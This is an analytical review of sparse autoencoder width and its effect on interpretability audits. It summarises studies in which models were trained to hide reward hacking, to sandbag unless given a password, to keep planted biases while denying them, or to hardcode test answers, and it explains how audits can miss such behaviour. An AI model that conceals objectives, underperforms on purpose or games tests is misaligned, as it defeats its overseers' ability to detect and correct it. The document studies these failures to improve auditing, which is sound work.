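The latents also pointed in less similar directions, which suggests less composition. Bussmann and colleagues compared dictionaries with widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000. As width grew, Matryoshka dictionaries mostly improved or held steady on the tests, while other designs often got worse. They conclude that the problems come from shortsighted training objectives, not from fundamental limits of the method.

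This supports the view that at least some splitting and absorption is an artefact. But the researchers chose the five widths, so the design doesn't identify a correct grain. It gives an auditor several grains in one dictionary, which makes the choice less important. Nesting may also bring back hedging. If the first 2,048 latents include "dog" but not "labrador", tilting "dog" towards labradors still lowers the error when reconstructing from those latents alone. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that training doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across runs or sparsity levels.

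Another design builds a tree into the dictionary, so that a child latent can be active only when its parent is. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest this because it allows the shorter code for birds and animals. It would also restore one of the inferences that make taxonomy useful, because an inactive parent would rule out all its children. But an imposed tree may not match the model's concepts. In the tree-structured dictionary that Grandien and colleagues tested, the children were rarely more specific than their parents.

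### Repeatable dictionaries

A different aim is to make training give the same result every time. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call a method nearly identifiable if, with unlimited data, independent runs produce almost the same directions and activations, apart from the order and sign of the latents. They prove that two autoencoders with exactly the same directions can reconstruct the data equally well yet activate different latents on the same input, which an auditor would miss by comparing only the directions.

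They also prove that runs will agree if the reconstruction error is low, the latents active on any one input, or on any two taken together, point in sufficiently different directions, and the data contains varied enough combinations of latents, so that no two always appear together.

To get closer to these conditions, they made three changes to a standard TopK dictionary. They let activations be negative, so that one latent can represent two opposite directions. They added a penalty on latents that are easily confused with others likely to be active at the same time. They also replaced the simple encoder with one that refines its output over five steps.

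On artificial data with 4,096 known features, the changes worked almost perfectly in the simpler of two tests. The overlap between the sets of latents that two runs activated, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.113 to 0.997. The results on real models were mixed:

| Dictionary | Error, Pythia 160M | Overlap, Pythia 160M | Overlap, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.519 |
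| With negative activations | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.524 |
| With the added penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.585 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.356 |

Allowing negative activations made the Pythia dictionaries much more repeatable, but slightly less accurate. The five-step encoder gave the lowest error and the least repeatable dictionaries. Nelson and colleagues blame the poor repeatability on the training process rather than the design, because a more accurate dictionary ought to be easier to reproduce.

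Every dictionary in these tests had 4,096 latents, and only the random seed changed. The experiments therefore address the disagreement between seeds, but they don't show whether the same latents would appear in a dictionary of a different width.

A dictionary can also be repeatable without being correct. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most, gives the same answer every time on the same data, but few people think its directions are a model's concepts. In the coloured-shapes example, every run might find the same non-atomic dictionary, with nine latents for combinations such as "blue square", because it gives the lowest loss.

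Nelson and colleagues treat repeatability as a minimum requirement, arguing that if two dictionaries give different accounts of a model's mechanism, they can't both be right. This holds for claims that a dictionary is the one complete list of features. It is less convincing for individual latents, because two runs could each find a different half of the true features, and every latent in both would be correct.

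### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest recent case for definite features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model's activation vector is exactly a sum of feature directions, with at most $K$ active on any input, and that these directions are distinct enough for the features to be read back. They then prove that the features are unique in a strong sense. No other dictionary that meets the same conditions can reproduce the vectors exactly with fewer than $K$ active latents, and any smaller dictionary would sometimes need at least $2K$.

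The theorem assumes that the features occur in every combination of $K$ and that their strengths vary freely. It therefore doesn't conflict with the coloured shapes, where the nine-latent dictionary is exact and uses only one latent at a time. One latent can replace "blue" and "square" if they always have the same strengths, but if the strengths vary, no finite list of mixtures reproduces every blue square exactly. The theorem also doesn't apply to the random dictionary of 1,000 directions, whose reconstructions are only approximate.

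Real dictionaries are approximate and probably much too small, so the next theorem matters more in practice. It says that a dictionary with $m$ latents will recover a feature if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m),$$

where $p_i$ is how often the feature occurs, $T(m)$ is the combined frequency of all features outside the $m$ most common, and $C$ is a constant whose value the theorem does not give. As the dictionary grows, $T(m)$ shrinks, and the dictionary should recover more and more of the features, starting with the most common. The dictionary has to use the right number of active latents, $K$, and come reasonably close to the lowest possible loss. Because $K$ is fixed, the dictionary gains nothing by using fewer latents, which removes the main reason for composition.

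The guarantee is weak. If feature frequency falls with the square of rank, a dictionary is sure to recover only a number of features proportional to the square root of its width, which is about 360 for 131,072 latents. In simulations, dictionaries recovered a much larger share. The proofs were completed using AI, and computer-checked versions have been published.

The theory makes three predictions: many latents in a narrow dictionary should reappear in every wider one, dictionaries trained on different texts should share latents, and a large enough dictionary should have latents for both parents and children. The researchers tested these on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search. They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on vectors from 90 million texts:

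- For both models, about 70% of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents had a close match (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in each of the five wider ones.
- Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, the median was 1%.
- On first letters, places and biological species, the average score for finding a latent that matched a category was highest in one of the two widest dictionaries, at every level of the hierarchy.

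They also found latents that disappeared as the dictionary grew and later came back. In a dictionary with 512 latents, one latent was active on most words starting with "a". With 2,048 latents, the nearest equivalent was active on all the words starting with "ah" but only 24% of those starting with "ab", because narrower latents were active on the others instead. With 131,072 latents, the broad latent was again active on at least 93% of the words in each group they listed, and the narrower latents remained.

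Pets illustrate their explanation. A dictionary with room for one latent learns a blend that is active on every pet. With room for two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent is active on all pets. With room for three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat". On this account, splitting is a stage that dictionaries pass through as they grow.

If this is right, the atomic features are neither the broadest nor the finest. One of the dictionaries had latents for food, for potatoes and for hash browns. Smith asks whether "dog" or "greyhound" is the proper unit, and the answer would be both, if the model represents both. A correct dictionary would then have no single grain, but there would still be a correct set of latents.

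Several things limit this evidence. It comes from embeddings of whole texts, not from the activations inside a chatbot, which the researchers name as a natural next test. When they gave the narrow dictionaries as many active latents as the widest ones, the "a" latent no longer disappeared, so the cause may have been too strict a limit on active latents rather than too little width. They infer the same fault in Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, where related latents still point in similar directions even though the dictionaries are very wide. But a researcher who trains a dictionary doesn't know $K$, and so has to choose a sparsity instead of a width.

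The theorem for parents and children also assumes that a child can be more strongly active than its parent. Absorption subtracts part of the child's activation from the parent's, so if the child is sometimes much stronger, the parent's activation would fall below zero, and activations in the dictionary can't be negative. Absorption remains possible when the child is never stronger, as with "short" and "starts with S" in the earlier calculation. Nobody has shown which case is more typical of language models. Chanin and colleagues found that absorption increased with width in Gemma 2 2B, though in dictionaries with no more than about 65,000 latents.

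A latent that persists across widths need not be atomic either, because dictionaries trained in the same way might repeat the same mixture at every width. To show how mixtures break up, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg used the latents of their widest dictionary in place of the unknown atoms, but a dictionary ten times wider might split those too. Comparing the two embedding models gives more independent support. About 11,000 latents in one model's widest dictionary had a match in the other's with a correlation of at least 0.7. That is a large number for two separately trained models, though it is only 8% of each dictionary.

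### How far to trust the improvements

Claims that a new design is better usually depend on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin (2026), who helped build SAEBench and led the work on absorption, audited six of its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He checked whether repeating a measure on the same dictionary gives the same score, whether scores rise as a dictionary trains, and whether they track the ground truth on artificial data with 16,384 known features.

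Two measures did badly. Spurious correlation removal scores a dictionary by how well switching off latents removes a known bias, such as gender in a classifier of professions. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether switching off the latents for one category harms detection of only that category. In some standard versions, both scores fell as dictionaries trained, which would make an untrained dictionary better than a trained one. On the artificial data, a perfect dictionary built from the true features scored lower on bias removal than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using either measure.

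Bussmann and colleagues had reported that Matryoshka dictionaries were considerably better on these two measures, so that part of their case is now weak. The audit doesn't affect their results on absorption, because Chanin left that measure out on the grounds that it tests for one specific fault. The drop in absorption from 0.49 to 0.05 is too large to dismiss easily, but it was measured only on the first letters of words.

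Small improvements are harder still to establish. Chanin trained 12 Matryoshka dictionaries, with three random seeds for each of four settings for the number of nested levels. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the settings, and four of those measured reconstruction. On many of the other 27, the best setting was different for each seed.

Nelson and colleagues' four designs scored between 0.906 and 0.909 on an SAEBench test that uses latents to classify texts. On the dictionary that Chanin examined, two single runs of such a test had to differ by at least 0.012 for the difference to be meaningful. The four designs differ by at most 0.003, so their scores are no evidence that making dictionaries more repeatable made their latents more useful.

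A dictionary may score well without learning much. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which researchers kept a dictionary's directions close to their random starting points, and it scored nearly as well as fully trained dictionaries on several common tests. The most reliable measure in Chanin's audit was a version of the classification test that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets instead of five. But he could compare scores with the truth only on artificial data, and he cautions that a measure that passes all his checks could still be wrong about a language model.

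## Whether audit results depend on the width chosen

The most direct test would be to audit one model with dictionaries of several different widths and compare the results. A limited search found no published study that does this, and such a study is the most relevant evidence missing from the dispute. However, some researchers have audited models with a dictionary of a single width, and others have measured how width changes the latents an auditor would rely on.

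### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can test an auditing method by hiding something in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model the objective of getting high scores by exploiting flaws in how training rewards answers (reward hacking), and trained it to conceal this. Three of the four teams that investigated the model identified the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

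That result doesn't show that the teams needed a dictionary. As Marks has pointed out, an ordinary search of the training data also did well. The game also involved only one model, and the same people can't replay it with another dictionary once they know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator, so they could repeat an audit as often as they liked. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, among them constant flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and scepticism about laws on AI. For each behaviour they trained four versions of the model, making 56 targets in all. They trained each version either on conversations that show the behaviour or on documents that describe it, and then used one of two methods to train it not to admit the behaviour. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, chatted with a target, used one extra tool if it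 had one, and finished with ten guesses. It did this 16 times for each target and tool, and a run succeeded if any of the ten guesses was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. The best tool, which used a second model to write varied text fragments for the target to continue, raised that to 58.0%. A sparse dictionary helped little on any of the four versions.

The company Goodfire had made the dictionary for the original Llama model. The researchers ran each target on 50 general questions and took the 50 most active latents at each token. They removed latents whose descriptions were only syntactic, dropped any token whose remaining latents had no common theme, and gave the agent the descriptions of the rest.

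The dictionary clearly seemed to help on one of the models that expressed scepticism about AI laws, where the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the dictionary. The agent saw latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and asked about AI policy until the model's answers showed its bias. If the dictionary made no difference, a gain this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but the researchers picked this example from 56 models. Other tools did better on this model, with 14 or 15 successes in 16 runs.

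In another case, the agent failed to use a good lead from the dictionary. The target wrote programs that hardcoded the expected answers to pass tests. The dictionary showed a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoding.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and others, is about models that sandbag, or hide their abilities during tests. One team prepared five models, some of which did worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password. A second team tried to identify which models were sandbagging. It classified only one of the five correctly, or two once it could also train them. The second team didn't use sparse dictionaries, because training one for each model would have taken too much time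 and effort.

After the game, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers tried the Goodfire dictionary on the two sandbagging models, which they called Cedar and Oak. Some of the most active latents were for programming errors, hedging and refusal, and these appeared more often than in the original Llama model. But the original model could also have been mistaken for a sandbagging one, because its most active latent on the tests was described as "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although it hadn't refused anything. Taylor and colleagues remain largely divided on how much the dictionary would have helped during the game.

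### The experiment nobody seems to have run

Both studies used dictionaries from the same Goodfire release, so neither can show whether another width would have done better. Sheshadri and colleagues tried eleven thresholds for the filter that drops tokens without a common theme, and also varied the steering strength and a cutoff for another tool, but they didn't vary the dictionary's width.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) comes closer to the right design. One check increases the dictionary size from about 32,000 latents to about 128,000 while keeping the model, layers, data, number of latents tested, intervention and scoring the same. The paper studies whether an auditor can predict the side effects of steering with a latent before trying it, rather than whether an auditor can find a hidden behaviour, but the same design would work for an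 audit.

AuditBench would be a natural place to try it. One round of 16 runs on each of the 56 models is 896 runs, so four widths would take 3,584. The researchers would have to retune the theme filter at each width, because a threshold that suits one dictionary might discard too much from another. They would also need to record both whether a relevant latent appeared and whether the agent guessed correctly. Otherwise they could blame the dictionary's width for a wrong guess when the agent had ignored a relevant latent, as it did with the programming model.

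### How width could change a verdict

An auditor who sees only the texts that activate a latent can't tell how many similar texts leave it inactive. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tests this by giving a language model 15 short texts that activate a latent and asking it to write ten more like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

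In a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, most of the latents tested had high sensitivity. But of 1,347 latents that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. The quality of the new texts didn't seem to explain these failures. Human judges who didn't know where each text came from rated 79% of the texts that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it.

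Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider, across seven designs and in dictionaries with up to a million latents. An inactive latent in a wider dictionary is therefore, on average, weaker evidence that its concept is absent. The comparison between widths is imperfect because Tian and colleagues could test only latents that were active often enough to supply 15 examples and that stayed active when the text was cut short. This excluded 51% of the latents at a width of about 65,000 and 79% at a million. The excluded latents include the rarely active ones, whose sensitivity matters most to an auditor looking for unusual behaviour.

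Width can also affect tests that score latents one at a time. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) judge latents by the model's weights, without running any text through it. One of their tests concerns attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. The model computes a "query" for each token and compares it with the "keys" of other tokens, which determines which of them it draws on. Liu and Deng compute the query that each latent's direction would produce in the next layer and compare it with the keys that all the latents would produce. A latent passes if its ten best matches would receive more than 95% of its attention in at least one of that layer's attention units.

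In dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, with 16,384 latents each, 53.8% of latents passed on average. In dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 latents each, only 9.8% did. Liu and Deng suggest that splitting may be one reason. Suppose that a direction $x$ plays some role in the model, and a latent with that direction gets a score $s$ against a particular key. If a wider dictionary replaces it with two latents whose directions are $\alpha x$ and $(1-\alpha)x$, their scores are

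$$\alpha s \quad\text{and}\quad (1-\alpha)s.$$

If a latent with score $s$ splits evenly into two, each replacement scores $0.5s$, so a fixed threshold of $0.6s$ would pass the original latent and reject both replacements.

The derivation omits the test's rescaling step. The test rescales every direction to a standard size before computing its score, so a shorter copy of $x$ would score almost exactly the same as $x$. The argument works better if the two new latents point in different directions that add up to $x$. If those directions are equally long and perpendicular, each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with $x$, so each keeps about 71% of the part of the score that comes from $x$.

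Liu and Deng give a second reason why results could depend on width, one that doesn't involve splitting. Each latent competes with all the others in its dictionary, so doubling the width doubles the number of competitors. But they compared two different models, and their explanation for the gap is a hypothesis. Even when the pass mark is lowered from 95% to 25%, 79.7% of latents pass for Gemma and 28.8% for Llama, so a strict threshold can't fully explain the gap. The derivation is most useful as a warning about rules that inspect latents one at a time.

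If an auditor inspects only latents that are active in enough transcripts, the result could depend on the dictionary's width. Suppose an auditor has 100 transcripts in which a model behaved suspiciously, and inspects only the latents active in at least 15 of them. In a narrow dictionary, one latent is active in 80 of the transcripts, so the auditor finds it. In a wider dictionary, that latent has split into eight, which are each active in a different ten of those 80 transcripts. None of the eight reaches 15, so the auditor reports that no latent explains the behaviour.

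The auditor could lower the threshold to ten, but would then have far more latents to check. Suppose the dictionary also has 10,000 latents that are unrelated to the behaviour, each active in 5% of all transcripts. One or two of them would be active in at least 15 of the suspicious transcripts by chance. About 280 would be active in at least ten, and the auditor would have to separate the eight relevant latents from these.

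A dictionary that is too narrow can also hide the behaviour, for instance if its only relevant latent is active in every transcript about money, honest or not. So an auditor can't avoid the problem by always choosing the narrower dictionary or always the wider one.

Rules that select latents by how strongly they activate also depend on grain. A combined latent, such as the one for "blue square", activates more strongly than separate latents for its parts, so an auditor who reads only the most active latents at each token, as in AuditBench, is more likely to see combinations. A filter that removes purely syntactic latents might also remove the narrow latents that a general concept splits into, if their descriptions mention only particular words. Nobody has measured how often either effect occurs in an audit.

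### Which claims survive a change of width

If an auditor finds a dangerous feature through a latent and then confirms it without relying on the dictionary, the finding holds whatever the dictionary's width. Once the agent in AuditBench asked the right questions, the model's answers showed its bias against AI laws, and they would have shown it whatever had prompted the questions. Peng and colleagues suggest that auditors use dictionaries to find unsuspected concepts that bias a model's outputs. An auditor can check such a concept by changing only that concept in the input and seeing whether the output changes.

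An experiment that edits the model's activations can also confirm a finding, but it needs more care. A common way to edit a latent is to change its value and replace the original activation vector with the dictionary's new reconstruction. This also throws away everything the dictionary had failed to reconstruct, which is usually more in a narrow dictionary than in a wide one. The measured effect could therefore change with width even if the latent stayed the same. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that avoids this by adding only the intended change to the original vector:

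$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}\,(f' - f),$$

where $f$ is the list of latent values before the edit and $f'$ the list after it. They add that the edited vector may still be unlike anything the model normally produces, so an auditor should compare the result with that of an equally large edit to some other latent.

A failed edit is harder to interpret. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a model may use a feature and still behave the same way without it, because another pathway does the same job. Splitting adds to the problem. In the invented example, switching off one of the eight latents would affect at most ten of the 100 transcripts, so an auditor might conclude that the latent has little to do with the behaviour.

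A claim based only on a latent's label is less reliable. The refusal latent in the original Llama model, for example, would have been a false alarm. A dictionary of another width might have ranked a different latent first or produced the same false alarm. Finding a latent at several widths shows that it is stable, but not that its description is right.

An auditor comparing two models can reduce one source of confusion by using the same dictionary for both. Taylor and colleagues did this with Cedar and the original Llama model. One latent, described as "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information", seemed more active on tests in Cedar than in the original, but only after the researchers had shifted Cedar's values upwards so that the two models matched on ordinary chat, where the latent was less active in Cedar. The latent wasn't among the most active, and its activity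 corresponded only weakly to how much Cedar was sandbagging, so someone who didn't already suspect sandbagging could easily have overlooked it.

The measured difference in that latent between the two models would still hold if we trained a wider dictionary. The claim that nothing else has changed has much less support. We have no particular reason to expect a dictionary made for the original model to contain a latent for something that further training added, and a wider one might lack it too.

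A wider dictionary normally reconstructs more, so a claim about coverage has to specify the dictionary as well as the measure. A claim that specifies both remains correct when someone trains a better dictionary.

Claims of absence depend most on width. If an auditor reports that a model has no latent for sandbagging, the reader needs to know why this dictionary would have had one, and why it would have been active on the texts the auditor used. To argue this convincingly, the auditor would need to estimate how common the property is likely to be, and show that the dictionary has latents for similar, equally rare properties and that those latents are reliably active on new examples. Repeating the audit with the same dictionary isn't a substitute, because the runs aren't independent. Five independent runs, each with a 50% chance of finding a behaviour, would all fail only about 3% of the time,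 but if the dictionary has no latent for the behaviour, repeated runs may not make finding it any more likely.

### What auditors can do about it

The simplest precaution is to search dictionaries of several widths and report which findings appear at which widths. In the invented example, an auditor who did this would have found the latent with the narrow dictionary but not with the wide one, and the disagreement would have been a reason to look further. Training dictionaries of each width with more than one random seed would help separate the effect of width from ordinary variation between runs.

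Treating the eight latents as one would also solve the problem, since together they easily pass the threshold, but forming the group is hard. Similar directions or descriptions would be a better guide than activity at the same time, because no two of the eight latents in the example are ever active together, and Dorrell's theory predicts the same for the products of a split. An auditor should form the groups without looking at the suspicious transcripts, or else test them on new ones, because with thousands of latents to choose from, an auditor could put together a group that covers almost any 100 transcripts.

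Another remedy is to choose the width that works best on planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues chose their theme filter's threshold this way, using 12 of their models, covering six behaviours.

A weakness of this approach is that all 12 models had the milder of the two kinds of training against confession. In the researchers' main results, the five tools that use a model's internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that learned their behaviour from documents and then had this milder training, but lowered it by between 3 and 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. A width that works best on easy targets might likewise be a poor choice for hard ones. The researchers also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that emerge gradually in ordinary training.

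Planted behaviours can also support a claim that a behaviour is absent, but only if there are many of them. If an auditor plants 20 behaviours and finds all 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that it's below 1%, the auditor would have to plant about 300 and find every one. Even then, the result applies only to behaviours like the planted ones.

A linear probe is a useful check because it doesn't depend on any dictionary's width. In the sandbagging game, probes for deception correctly flagged Cedar on many of the tests. But they also flagged harmless models with unrelated quirks, and they missed Oak, which was sandbagging on only one test. After the game, the researchers trained new probes on examples of sandbagging. These also missed Oak, and they didn't flag Cedar on one set of reasoning problems where it was underperforming. An auditor has more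 reason to trust a finding that both a probe and a latent support, but a model may still be sandbagging when neither detects it.

For some dangers, a developer doesn't need a reliable detector. In the same game, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from a test brought out its full ability on that test. Some of the harmless models also improved, so the training didn't reliably show which models had been sandbagging. But a developer who only wants to know what a model can do could train it this way before testing it, without having to find a latent for sandbagging at any width.
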